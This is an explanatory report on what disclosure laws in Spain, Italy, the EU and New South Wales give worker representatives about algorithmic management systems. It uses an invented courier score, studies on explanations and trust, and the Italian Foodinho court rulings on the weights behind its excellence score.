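# What disclosure to non-expert representatives can reveal about an AI system

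## What is disclosed, to whom, and what counts as finding harm?

Many employers and public bodies use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a shift, whose CV reaches a recruiter, and which benefit claims an official checks twice. In the workplace this is called algorithmic management, and it includes software that allocates work or monitors, scores or disciplines workers. Laws in several countries now require organisations to disclose something about these systems to the people affected, or to bodies that represent them. The hope is that outsiders who can see how a system works will notice when it does harm, though most of them have never trained a model or read any code.

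A union official may receive a document about a scoring system and have to tell members whether the system harms them. In Spain the document may well follow the questionnaire that Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues drew up for the labour ministry in *Algorithmic information in the workplace* (2022). Its 16 questions cover the type of technology, the inputs and their importance, the data behind the system, its error rate, the powers of any human reviewer and, near the end, whether there is evidence of potential bias. The employer fills in the answers, and few officials have the background to check them. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that many unions lack the expertise or capacity to deal with algorithms at work.

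### Representatives and the six forms of disclosure

In this report, a representative is a person or body that is entitled to information on behalf of others and is not trained in machine learning. The official is one example. Another is a works council, which a company's employees elect and which has legal rights to information and consultation. Safety representatives, lay board members, citizens' panels and regulators with generalist staff are also representatives. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments on explanations, separates affected people, who want to contest a decision, from regulators, who check a system against the law. Representatives do some of both, but they contest decisions for a group, so they have to look for patterns that no single member could see from their own case.

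Representatives receive information in six forms. One is a written description, a plain-language account of a system's purpose, inputs, rules and weights, without code or data. The campaign group Privacy International wants companies to publish one for every algorithm that affects how they treat workers. In its recommendations, *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, a sample entry for a system that flags workers for dismissal lists customer reports and feedback as high in importance, hours on the platform as medium and location data as low.

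Source code is the program as its programmers wrote it. An explanation, usually generated by software, identifies which inputs led a model to a given decision. Privacy International wants explanations to be specific enough that a courier learns how many deliveries the firm expected on a certain date and how many it counted, not just that the courier is slow.

Counterfactual access lets representatives submit cases to a system, change one input and compare the outputs. A company might provide a sandbox, a copy of the system cut off from the live one, in which a drivers' union could invent ride requests and driver positions and see which driver gets each job. Outcome records are logs of what the system decided for real people, with the inputs and results. An audit is an examination by a specialist, and the representative receives only the specialist's report.

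These forms of disclosure leave very different amounts of work to readers. The company decides what goes into a written description, and an auditor decides what to test. Nobody has made such choices for a log of 50,000 shift bookings, so readers must work out for themselves where to look.

### Rules, trained models, weights and proxies

Some systems follow rules that a person wrote. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give a simplified example from food delivery. The software excludes riders more than one kilometre from the restaurant. It scores the rest, half on how near they are and half on how many hours they were available at busy times over the past two weeks, and offers the order to the highest scorer. If that rider declines, the software offers it to the next highest. Someone with no technical training can follow these rules and work out by hand how the software would treat a particular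 rider.

The two halves are weights. A weight is how strongly one input counts in a score. In a hand-written rule, a manager or programmer picks each weight.

A trained model instead learns its behaviour from data. Developers feed software a large set of past cases, say ten years of personnel files, and the software adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the patterns in those cases. The source code mostly contains instructions for learning, so reading it does not reveal the behaviour the model has learned. Simple trained models still have a short list of weights that a person can inspect. Large ones have millions of internal numbers, none of which means anything alone, so the honest entry under "rules" in a questionnaire may be that nobody can state them.

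A proxy is an input that stands in for a protected trait because the two tend to occur together. Evening availability is a proxy for caring duties, since people who look after children or elderly parents tend to be busy then. Proxies occur in both hand-written rules and trained models, and a lay reader's most natural check, looking for forbidden words, misses them. The 2021 collective agreement between the delivery company Just Eat and two Spanish unions bans data that could produce discrimination, and gives sex and nationality as examples. An official who checks a list of inputs for those two words will not find them in a score built on evening hours. The ministry guide's delivery example, included only to illustrate what a parameter is, gives half the weight to availability at busy times.

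### A courier score with four harms

The following firm is invented, and later sections test each form of disclosure on it. It has 400 couriers. Every courier has a score, made up of four inputs that each run from 0 to 100:

Score = 0.35 × deliveries + 0.35 × high-demand hours + 0.20 × customer rating + 0.10 × attendance

The top third, about 133 people, book their shifts first. Everyone else chooses from what remains.

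Suppose a courier has 70 for deliveries, 60 for high-demand hours, 90 for customer rating and 100 for attendance. The score is 24.5 + 21 + 18 + 10 = 73.5. A colleague who collects her children at five has only 20 for high-demand hours. Her record is otherwise the same, but she scores 59.5. If the first courier joins a strike and attendance drops to 80, the score falls to 71.5. That drop may make no difference, or it may push the courier out of the top third, depending on how many people are close to the cut-off. The score also reinforces itself, because couriers who book first can take the busy shifts, which raises their high-demand hours and therefore their next score.

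The system does four kinds of harm:

- (a) Missing a booked shift lowers attendance even when the courier was on strike or ill.
- (b) High-demand hours act as a proxy for having no caring duties.
- (c) A location fault records 12 couriers as absent when they were present.
- (d) The score fails for 1 account in 200, those with names in a non-Latin script. In this firm that means two people.

Harm (a) comes from how the firm defines attendance, and a manager may have chosen that definition or may never have thought about strikes. Harm (b) can occur even when every figure and calculation is correct. Harm (c) comes from putting wrong data into a sound formula. Harm (d) comes from a defect that 398 couriers will never encounter.

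They also differ in law. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, and (b) may qualify if most of the couriers with caring duties are women. The firm could argue that rewarding people who work at busy times is justified because it needs them then, but it could not justify (c) this way.

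This case is easier than many real ones because the score is a hand-written rule with four inputs, while many real systems are trained models with far more. If a form of disclosure cannot reveal a harm here, it is unlikely to do better with those systems.

### What counts as detection

Detection means noticing a harm that exists, with enough evidence to act, and without raising false alarms. An official who objects to every system will never miss a harm, but gives the employer and the members no useful information.

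Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people notice faint tones, sorts judgements of this kind into four outcomes:

| | Harm exists | No harm exists |
|---|---|---|
| Representative reports harm | Hit | False alarm |
| Representative reports none | Miss | Correct rejection |

*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) applied the scheme to pay rises. Participants first learned which scores on three criteria entitle an employee to a rise. They then reviewed many cases, each showing a name, a portrait, the scores and a panel's decision, and flagged decisions that looked biased. Because the researchers knew which decisions broke the rule, they could measure separately two things that a count of complaints combines: sensitivity, which is the ability to tell suspect decisions from sound ones, and response bias, which is the readiness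 to call something discrimination.

The details of a case mostly affected how readily participants flagged it. They needed less evidence when the case fitted the familiar picture of discrimination, such as a woman being refused a pay rise. The harm done by a decision also had a large effect on their readiness to flag it, but only a small effect on their sensitivity. If representatives are like these participants, an official who expects a system to disadvantage women will be quick to object but no better at knowing when the objection is right. The 12 couriers with a location fault don't fit a familiar picture of discrimination, so they may get less attention than they should.

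In the pay-rise task, the experimenters supplied the standard of fairness, a convenience that real life lacks. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that nobody can score how well people detect unfairness without first choosing a standard. In the courier firm, (c) and (d) are faults by the firm's own standards. Whether flagging (b) is a hit or a false alarm depends on what one thinks a firm may fairly reward.

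Representatives also need evidence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who oversee a system need both the understanding to recognise when to step in and the control to do it. Representatives seldom have that control. They cannot overrule a score, but they can file a grievance, bargain, complain to a regulator or go to court, and in each case the other side will ask for proof. For (c), names, dates and something that places the couriers at work might be enough, but a hunch that the app is unreliable will not. For (b), no individual's file would be enough, however complete, because the effect of a proxy shows up in comparisons between groups. Gaube and colleagues accordingly treat fairness between groups as something to watch in aggregate data over days or weeks.

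### Why understanding, trust and satisfaction are different things

Much of the research on explainable AI, the field that tries to make models intelligible to people, includes no human study, which limits what it can show about whether disclosure leads to detection. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers in the field and found a human study in 128 of them (0.7 per cent). Their keyword filter may have missed some, but it would have to have missed a great many for human studies to be common.

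Researchers who do recruit people often ask them how they feel about the system. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a lot of earlier work examines whether explanations increase trust, perceived usefulness or satisfaction. In a recent example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised participants' ratings of their own understanding, and their trust in the AI rose along with those ratings. This finding is useful to a company that wants people to use its product, but a works council has no particular interest in trusting the system more.

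Satisfaction is a poor guide even to whether an explanation contains any information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had people practise chess puzzles with a computer that recommended moves. One group read empty explanations ("This move is the most advantageous"), another read useful ones that named the tactic, and a third read none. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. On later puzzles without help, people who had read useful explanations averaged 0.129 on a measure combining speed and accuracy, while those who had read empty ones averaged 0.102. The group with no explanations averaged 0.110, which was not significantly different from the useful group's score.

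People can trust a model more while noticing fewer of its problems. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every Black man graduating from law school will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 people eight of its predictions, with varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant detail. People who saw the most detail trusted the model more than those who saw the least (25.3 against 16.8 on the trust scale). Of the 28 people who saw the least detail, 12 remarked on a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the two fuller versions. Nobody in any group worked out the rule. The sample is small and the model's discrimination is exaggerated, but the exaggeration should have made it easy to spot.

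Understanding probably matters more, but asking people whether they understand is not much use. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an experiment in which thin explanations of single decisions gave people, especially non-experts, an illusion of understanding, so it is better to test them. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers understood a dashboard showing how a job-matching algorithm treated different groups. After using it, the median participant scored 43 per cent. Yet 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that fared worst on a trait of their choice. Neither tested nor self-rated understanding predicted who would succeed, but time spent on the task did.

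So people can find a disparity without understanding the measure that reveals it, at least when a screen shows them the worst-off groups. Verheyden and colleagues warn that such users may go wrong when they have to justify a finding or weigh one measure against another, as a representative facing an employer must. Detection also requires recognizing when no group is harmed, which their test didn't measure. The researchers had planted biases in the data and asked everyone to name the group that suffered most, so the result doesn't show how many of the 70 would have wrongly named a group in a fair system.

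## What do disclosure laws oblige organisations to hand over, and does it arrive?

Representatives can judge a system only on what an organisation gives them, and until recently few laws required organisations to give them information specifically about software. Works councils had general rights to information on matters such as redundancies, and individuals had data protection rights over their own records. Since 2021, Spain, Italy, the European Union and the Australian state of New South Wales have passed rules on algorithms or AI at work. These rules differ in who receives the information, how much detail it contains and what an employer risks by withholding it, but most entitle the recipient to little more than a written description.

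### Spain's two duties

In May 2021 the Spanish government adopted a decree-law, *Real Decreto-ley 9/2021, de 11 de mayo* (BOE, 2021), mainly to make app-based delivery riders employees. It also added a one-sentence point (d) to Article 64.4 of the Workers' Statute, the country's basic employment law. This point entitles a works council to learn from the company the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions about working conditions, or about getting and keeping a job. The right applies in every sector, not just delivery. The decree-law grew out of a deal between the government, two union confederations and two employers' confederations, so organised business had accepted it at the start.

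*Workers vs Algorithms* (Carmen Villarroel Luque, Verfassungsblog, 2021) listed the Spanish provision's gaps within weeks of its adoption. The provision doesn't define "parameters", "rules" or "instructions". It requires the company to inform the works council periodically but sets no interval, and comparable Spanish rights run on six-month or yearly cycles, which is slow for software that a firm can change overnight. The provision also gives the council no power over the algorithm, so a council that finds something wrong has to use ordinary remedies, such as a discrimination claim.

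At the invented courier firm, the works council could reasonably expect to receive the four inputs, their weights and the rule that the top third books first. The council and the firm might well disagree about whether "rules" include the definition of a missed shift, which disadvantages strikers. Point (d) would not entitle the council to the booking records or a list of who is usually in the top third.

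Sources disagree about whether small companies must disclose. Villarroel Luque thought they were exempt, because works councils exist only where there are at least 50 workers. Eurofound's *Spain* (2023), an entry in the EU agency's database of employment rules, records no size threshold. The Workers' Statute gives elected staff delegates in smaller workplaces the same powers as a works council, so the workers left out are those in workplaces where nobody has been elected. Couriers whom a platform treats as self-employed are also left out, since they have no works council to ask on their behalf. Eurofound noted in 2023 that Glovo and Uber Eats were still hiring freelancers despite the new law.

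Spain added a duty towards individual workers in *Real Decreto 723/2026, de 9 de septiembre* (BOE, 2026), which took effect on 5 October 2026. Article 3.2.k, as described in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026), requires employers to tell every worker in writing that algorithmic or automated decision systems exist. If a system feeds into decisions on hours, tasks, pay, promotion, place of work or dismissal, the employer must also explain the system's guidelines, criteria and operating rules.

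New recruits must get this information before they start work. Existing workers can ask for it, and the employer then has 30 working days to answer, according to Rijo. The labour ministry's press release, *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho a la información de las condiciones* (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, 2026), gives the limit as "30 days", which would be nearly two weeks shorter if it means calendar days. Employers must announce any relevant change by the day it takes effect, and they must keep proof that they sent the information. For some other items on the decree's list, they can refer the worker to a statute or collective agreement, but they cannot do that for algorithms, so they have to describe the system they actually use.

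The decree generally excludes jobs that last four weeks or less, which matters in delivery, where turnover is high. It gives everyone else a second way to get the description to a representative. A courier in a firm with no works council can now request it and take it to a union.

### Italy, the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act

Spain's 2026 decree and Italy's Legislative Decree 104/2022 both put a 2019 EU directive on transparent working conditions into national law, and both added rules on algorithms. Italy's rules were more demanding. Employers had to tell workers and workplace unions what a system was for, its logic, the kinds of data and main parameters it used, its level of accuracy, and any potentially discriminatory impact of the measures used to assess that accuracy. Nothing in the Spanish texts comes as close as this last requirement to making employers look for harm.

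In 2023 a new Italian government narrowed the duty, which now covers only fully automated systems and exempts anything under industrial or commercial secrecy. Suppose a dispatcher at the courier firm glances at the ranking every Monday and approves it. The firm could argue that a person makes the decision and that it therefore owes nobody a description, even though the dispatcher's approval doesn't change the couriers' shifts.

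The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Spanish law, but it applies only to digital labour platforms, companies that organise work through an app or website. A platform must disclose the main parameters of its decision systems and their relative importance, which in the courier score means the weights. It must also disclose its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Individual workers get a concise version, and representatives get a comprehensive one before the platform introduces a system, before it makes significant changes and whenever they ask. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its systems affect workers and give representatives the results. Larger platforms must pay for an expert to help the representatives.

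The EU's AI Act covers far more workplaces but requires much less disclosure. Under Article 26(7), before an employer uses a high-risk AI system on workers, it must inform them and their representatives. High-risk systems include those for hiring, allocating tasks and evaluating performance. The employer need only tell them that the system will apply to the workers concerned. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but PwC's *La gestion algoritmica de personas y sus reglas* (2026) gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in employment, following a political agreement on amendments known as the AI omnibus.

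The courier score would probably fall outside the AI Act even then, because a manager wrote the formula and the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Spanish provisions cover algorithms of any kind, including formulas like this one.

| Law | Who receives information | What they receive | When | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Article 64.4(d) | Works council or staff delegates | Parameters, rules and instructions | At no fixed interval | €7,500 |
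| Spain, Royal Decree 723/2026 | Each worker | Existence of the system; its criteria and operating rules if it affects working conditions | Before the job starts; within 30 working days if existing staff ask | €750 |
| Italy, Decree 104/2022 as amended in 2023 | Each worker and workplace unions | Purpose, logic, data, main parameters, accuracy, potentially discriminatory impact | Before the job starts; 24 hours before a change | €5,000 a month |
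| EU Platform Work Directive | Each platform worker and their representatives; authorities on request | Main parameters and their relative importance; grounds for suspension | For representatives, before use, before significant changes and on request | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Representatives and affected workers | Notice that a high-risk system will apply to them | Before use, from 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

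The Spanish fines come from the general law on labour offences, which treats a failure to inform representatives as serious and a failure to inform one worker as minor. A firm with 400 couriers might well prefer paying €7,500 to arguing about strike days. The directive's maximum fine is the same as that for the most serious breaches of data protection law, and it would worry a platform of any size.

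### Inspection in New South Wales

New South Wales instead used workplace safety law. Its Digital Work Systems Act 2026 requires businesses to consider whether software that allocates work puts people's health at risk, for example through excessive workloads or monitoring. A union official who holds an entry permit and suspects a breach can require the business to help them "access and inspect" the system. This power is subject to guidelines from SafeWork NSW, the state's safety regulator, so its value will depend on what those guidelines let an official open, copy or try out.

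European legislators have given representatives no comparable power. An official who can examine the system could check the employer's description against what the software does, which no one can do from a written description alone. But the official must already suspect a breach before asking. The power is therefore better suited to a case like that of the 12 couriers whom the app marks absent, because they will complain, than to one like the evening-hours proxy, which nobody may ever suspect.

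### What an explanation must contain

These laws all leave open how good a description has to be. The fullest answer so far comes from an Austrian case. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. CK asked for this information, and an Austrian court found that the agency had not supplied it. When the city of Vienna declined to enforce that judgment, CK went back to court, and the judges asked the EU Court of Justice what the GDPR's phrase means.

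The Court answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, the courier who collects her children at five would learn that she scores 59.5 with 20 for high-demand hours and would score 73.5 with 60.

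She learns from this what is holding her back, but neither she nor her union learns that other parents are in the same position. The Court had no reason to consider this, because the right belongs to one person asking about one decision. The right also covers only decisions that software makes on its own and that significantly affect the person.

Spanish unions want to apply the standard to works councils too. CCOO, one of the country's two largest union confederations, argues in a legal study that the judgment bears directly on Article 64.4(d) and that transparency is a positive duty, so an employer cannot wait to be asked. This is a union's reading of a judgment about a different right, but it has some force. It would be odd if a council entitled to "rules and instructions" could be given something less intelligible than any one of its members could demand.

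### Trade secrets, cost and breadth

Employers' most common objection is that disclosure would give away trade secrets. A delivery company competes partly on how well it matches couriers to orders, and a rival could copy a good method from a sufficiently exact description. Spain's Workers' Statute allows a company, in exceptional cases, to withhold specific information about industrial, financial or commercial secrets if disclosure could, on objective criteria, obstruct its operations or seriously damage it. In the preamble to the 2021 decree-law, the government took the view that information about the effects of algorithms on labour does not call such secrets into question. An employer can read that passage as a promise that secrets will stay protected, while a union can take it as confirmation that none of this information is secret.

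Works councils also have a duty of confidentiality, so a company can inform them without making its methods public. Villarroel Luque regards the duty as a drawback because it keeps what councils learn out of public debate and away from researchers. Under the Statute, the duty covers only information that the company has expressly given in confidence and has a legitimate reason to protect. But a company that marks every page confidential can make a cautious council afraid to consult its own members, who are the people who know whether the app recorded them correctly.

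The courts have moved towards the unions' position. Villarroel Luque describes how German courts once let people learn the general logic and list of parameters behind their credit scores but treated everything else as a trade secret, so people could not tell how their scores had come about. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides what the person may see. Italy's exemption for secret systems seems hard to reconcile with this ruling when a worker relies on the GDPR.

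This procedure seems a fair answer to the objection, but it is slow for someone who is losing shifts now. Firms also have a much more plausible case for keeping some facts secret than others. A rival might profit from knowing the exact weights in a sophisticated model, but it would gain very little from learning that a firm counts a strike day as an absence, which is what the couriers most need to know.

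The next complaint is about cost. PwC warns that personnel departments will have to adapt their usual tools to complex demands, on top of the many things they already report to representatives. According to Eurofound, nobody reimburses them. The Spanish government said in the 2021 preamble that the change added no administrative burden, which is hard to believe because writing anything down takes some work. The standard form that the 2026 decree promises employers is a better reply, although the duty applies whether or not the form is ready. For a score with four inputs, the work might take an afternoon. The burden is real for an employer that bought a trained model from a supplier and does not know the model's rules, but that employer is also using a system on its staff that it cannot explain.

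The lawyer Ignacio Esteban Ros makes the most detailed criticism of the Spanish decree's breadth in El Derecho's *Nuevas obligaciones de información laboral* (2026). The EU's 2019 directive gives employers a week to supply basic information and a month for the rest, while the decree requires everything before the job begins. The decree also adds equality plans, harassment protocols and pension contributions to the list, and employers must give new written notice whenever those contributions change. Esteban Ros accepts that some additions are justified. But the Workers' Statute lets the government set only the "terms and deadlines" of the information workers receive, and he cites the algorithm clause as the clearest example of a rule that may have exceeded that power.

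The government answers in the preamble to *Real Decreto 723/2026, de 9 de septiembre* (BOE, 2026), which bases the algorithm clause on several articles of the AI Act. One, Article 2(11), lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does, and it is not limited to high-risk systems. The others concern high-risk AI, and the employment rules for such systems do not apply until December 2027. Article 2(11) leaves Spain room for a disclosure duty, but Esteban Ros questions whether the government could create it by decree, without parliament. If an employer challenges the clause on that ground, a court could strike it out without affecting Article 64.4(d), because parliament later adopted that 2021 provision as a statute.

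A broad definition covers even trivial software, and a manager who sorts a rota by seniority in a spreadsheet has arguably used an algorithm. But the Italian amendment shows the risk of narrowing the definition: if the law exempts every system with a person somewhere in the process, employers can easily avoid disclosure.

### What has arrived so far

Most platform workers in Europe cannot yet use the directive's rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reported the next day that all but four had missed the date. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had named three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, on 1 December. The fourth is probably Lithuania, which is tagged with those three in *Csak négy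 ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

Simet and Bacciarelli put the number of people working through apps in the EU at about 43 million. They report that about half of the remaining countries were debating bills at the start of December. France was still drafting. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) recount in *Employees without Employers* that Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, had to call on the federal government to produce a draft before the deadline.

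Spain, which was first in 2021, opened a two-week public consultation on its bill on 31 July 2026, four months before the deadline. In the consultation document, *Consulta pública previa sobre el anteproyecto de ley* (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social, 2026), the labour ministry acknowledges that the directive goes further than existing Spanish law. The bill will also have to fit a new International Labour Organization convention, the first treaty on platform work, which includes duties on algorithmic transparency. Spain's record on the 2019 directive is not encouraging. Spain had to put that directive into national law by August 2022, and the 2026 decree implements only part of it.

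Because of the delay, a union in Madrid or Berlin that asks a platform for its main parameters and their weights has to rely on older rights. A worker generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until national law incorporates it. On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can ask the Court of Justice to fine countries that do not. Workers outside platforms are waiting for a Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission planned to propose at the end of 2026. It began consulting unions and employers in December 2025, with algorithmic management among the subjects.

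Article 64.4(d) has been in force since August 2021, long enough for requests and replies to have built up, but they are hard to count because the law created no register of them. Villarroel Luque notes that soon after the law passed, a union asked for a register of algorithms, along with rights to an audit and to fuller explanations.

Some employers appear to refuse disclosure. CCOO's guide for its representatives, *La regulación laboral de la gestión algorítmica*, draws on a study by the union's lawyers of how to contest a company's refusal. It cites C-203/22 and a 2025 Spanish Supreme Court judgment that gave a transparency group access to a government program's source code. In Italy, unions have had to go to court to obtain information from delivery platforms. Unlike these disputes, cases where a works council never asks for information leave no documents. They may well be more common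 than refusals if many unions lack the expertise to deal with algorithms, as Tea Jarc told Euronews.

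## What can a written description of rules and weights reveal?

In December 2022, three unions in Palermo wrote to the food delivery companies Uber Eats and Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy, to ask how their software managed couriers. The unions belong to CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation. Neither company supplied the information, and the unions sued both. The rulings in these cases, and in a parallel one in Turin, record what the companies eventually disclosed, what the unions made of it and what the judges thought was missing.

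### Three orders to disclose

Uber Eats replied to the union request only that the conditions of Italy's disclosure statute were not met. In an order of March 2023, the Tribunale di Palermo (2023) listed what remained unknown. Uber Eats let couriers use the app only if their average rating was above a minimum, which it could change at its sole discretion, and it had not explained how it set that minimum. It matched couriers to orders by availability, location and "other factors". It named only one of these factors, the likelihood that a courier would accept an order, estimated from past behaviour. Uber Eats argued that it had already informed the couriers, but the judge held that a union has its own right to the information.

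After the unions sued, Foodinho gave them some information while denying that they had any right to it. Peluso (2023), in *Obbligo informativo e sistemi integralmente automatizzati*, explains why the Palermo court found this information inadequate in June 2023. Foodinho gave couriers an "excellence score", and those with high scores booked their working slots first. The company told the unions the four factors behind the score (customer feedback, high-demand slots, number of orders, and turning up for booked slots), but not how much each one counted. It explained why it used facial recognition and location tracking, but not how they worked or how reliable they were. The court accepted that trade secrecy could protect source code and mathematical formulas. Foodinho had not shown that trade secrecy covered anything else, so the court ordered it to disclose the rest and to pay for any delay.

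In Turin, CGIL's unions asked Foodinho for the same information in April 2023 and sued in May. The evening before the July hearing, the company emailed them an expanded notice, and the next day it asked the court to close the case. The Tribunale di Torino (2023) instead went through the notice point by point. This version did give weights: 45 per cent for the number of orders, 31 per cent for customer feedback, 19 per cent for high-demand slots and 5 per cent for missed bookings. The judge still found it vague because it left out how much a bad review or a missed booking lowered the score, how quickly old data lost its effect, and how the app chose between two couriers at the same pick-up point with the same kind of vehicle. The court ordered full disclosure in August 2023 and confirmed the order the following March, according to Maraga (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency, union information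 rights and strategic litigation*.

Foodinho also tried to rely on the 2023 amendment that limits the duty to fully automated systems. The Turin judge pointed out that the order-assignment software runs every ten seconds, which leaves no time for a person to decide anything. Staff who step in only when something goes wrong do not change this, the judge said. The dispatcher who approves the invented firm's ranking at a glance is a harder case. The judge cited European guidance that counts a person's involvement only if it includes a meaningful assessment, and a glance may not qualify.

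### From criteria to groups

Soon after the June order, the Palermo unions brought a second case, this time arguing that the excellence score was discriminatory. They had little data of their own. According to Foodinho, eight of its Palermo couriers belonged to one of the three unions and none to the other two. The unions offered no statistics and named no victims, and Foodinho objected that a court could not find discrimination in the abstract. The Tribunale di Palermo (2023) rejected that objection in November 2023. Italian law lets unions sue over collective discrimination even when individual victims are not readily identifiable, and the judge held that a real potential for harm was enough.

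The judge, Fabio Montalto, first asked whether the score put anyone at a disadvantage. Foodinho said the score affected only who booked first, not how many orders a courier received, and that few slots ever filled up. Montalto replied that choosing hours before others is already an advantage, and that if a few slots do fill up, the disadvantage is real even if infrequent.

The score rewarded the number of deliveries over the past 28 days and work around dinner time at weekends and on public holidays. The judge reasoned that couriers who are older, disabled or looking after relatives are likely to manage less of both. Foodinho did not know which of its couriers were in these groups, but he did not accept this as a defence. In his view, a company that makes workers compete and deliberately ignores their circumstances discriminates indirectly.

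The penalty for missed bookings applied whatever the reason for an absence, so a courier on strike lost points like anyone else. Foodinho answered that this factor counted for only 5 per cent, and that strikers could avoid the penalty by checking in and then refusing orders. The judge held that a company cannot dictate how its workers strike. He ordered Foodinho to consult the unions and then draw up a plan to remove the discrimination, and to pay the unions €40,000.

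De Petris (2024), in *Il potenziale discriminatorio multifattoriale dell'algoritmo di Glovo*, compares the Palermo ruling with a Bologna court's 2020 decision against Deliveroo, which centred on late cancellations. The Palermo judge examined more of the criteria and found more groups at a disadvantage. He took each criterion in turn and asked who would find it hard to meet, a method any attentive official could follow.

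One of the method's two weaknesses is that an apparently neutral rule is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Foodinho invoked business freedom only in general terms and otherwise said that its rules protected couriers. A better-prepared company with the same score might win by arguing, for example, that it needs couriers when people order dinner.

The other weakness is that the reader has to know the groups well. The unions also claimed religious discrimination, and the judge agreed in the case of observant Jews, who cannot work on Saturdays. He thought Adventists were unaffected because the unions had said that Adventists rest on Fridays. But Seventh-day Adventists keep the same Sabbath as Jews, from Friday evening to Saturday evening. It ends at nightfall, so in winter neither group has to miss the Saturday dinner shift. The judge seems to have overlooked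 one group and overstated the effect on the other, at least for part of the year. A few conversations with couriers might have corrected both mistakes.

It is unclear how much the disclosure duty contributed to this result. The judgment does not state where the unions learned the criteria. It treats them as undisputed and quotes the June order, which records that Foodinho had sent part of the requested information after the unions sued. The 5 per cent figure came from Foodinho's defence. But Foodinho also told the Turin court that it gave couriers this information when they joined, in their contracts and on its website, and the Italian data protection authority had described the scoring system in a 2021 decision. The unions could probably have listed the criteria without the disclosure statute, but the statute helped put them beyond dispute, which is useful to a representative who has to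 prove a case.

### The claim about facial recognition

The unions lost one of their claims, which was that Foodinho's limits on failed face checks discriminated by geographical origin. Foodinho's app checked each courier's face at least once a day and blocked new bookings after a certain number of failed attempts. The limit was 6 in Padua and Reggio Emilia, 8 in Palermo and Genoa, 17 in Turin and 18 in L'Aquila.

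The judge disagreed for three reasons. Couriers in different cities do not compete with each other, so a courier in Palermo loses nothing when one in Turin gets more attempts. The limits depend on where people work, not where they come from, and Foodinho had based them on how often it found couriers illegally passing their accounts to others. Finally, the judge considered eight attempts fair and the block a proportionate way to fight the exploitation of workers through borrowed accounts.

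The unions had found a real difference in the rules but concluded too quickly that it was harmful. This kind of false alarm is easy to raise from a written description, because differences between numbers are easy to see on paper. The software might also fail more often on some faces than on others, which would be more serious but would not show up in a list of attempt limits.

### What the weights add

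Suppose the invented firm publishes its four inputs but not their weights, as Foodinho did at first. Couriers X and Y compare their figures and want to know who will book first.

| | Deliveries | High-demand hours | Customer rating | Attendance | Score under the firm's weights | Score if deliveries count 0.55 and high-demand hours 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 40 | 90 | 100 | 70 | 78 |
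| Y | 60 | 80 | 90 | 50 | 72 | 68 |

Y leads by 2 points under the real weights and trails by 10 under the alternative. Both sets of weights fit the same list of inputs, so the list alone does not show whether X or Y ranks higher. Even a small change can reverse the order, since X overtakes Y once the firm moves slightly more than 0.03 of the weight from high-demand hours to deliveries.

Weights also determine how much harm a proxy does. The courier who collects her children at five scores 14 points below her colleague on high-demand hours under the firm's weights, but would score only 6 points below under the alternative. A union that knows the weights can bargain over a specific number. If it knows only the inputs, it can ask for little more than the removal of a criterion.

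On 15 December 2025, the Palermo court rejected Foodinho's challenge to the June 2023 order. According to *Controvento*, a handbook by NIdiL CGIL, one of the winning unions, the court held that the company does not have to hand over the mathematical formula but must disclose the weight of each factor, how the factors interact and whether some prevail over others. It found that Foodinho had still not done so. The handbook does not explain why the percentages Foodinho gave the Turin unions more than two years before the judgment were not enough.

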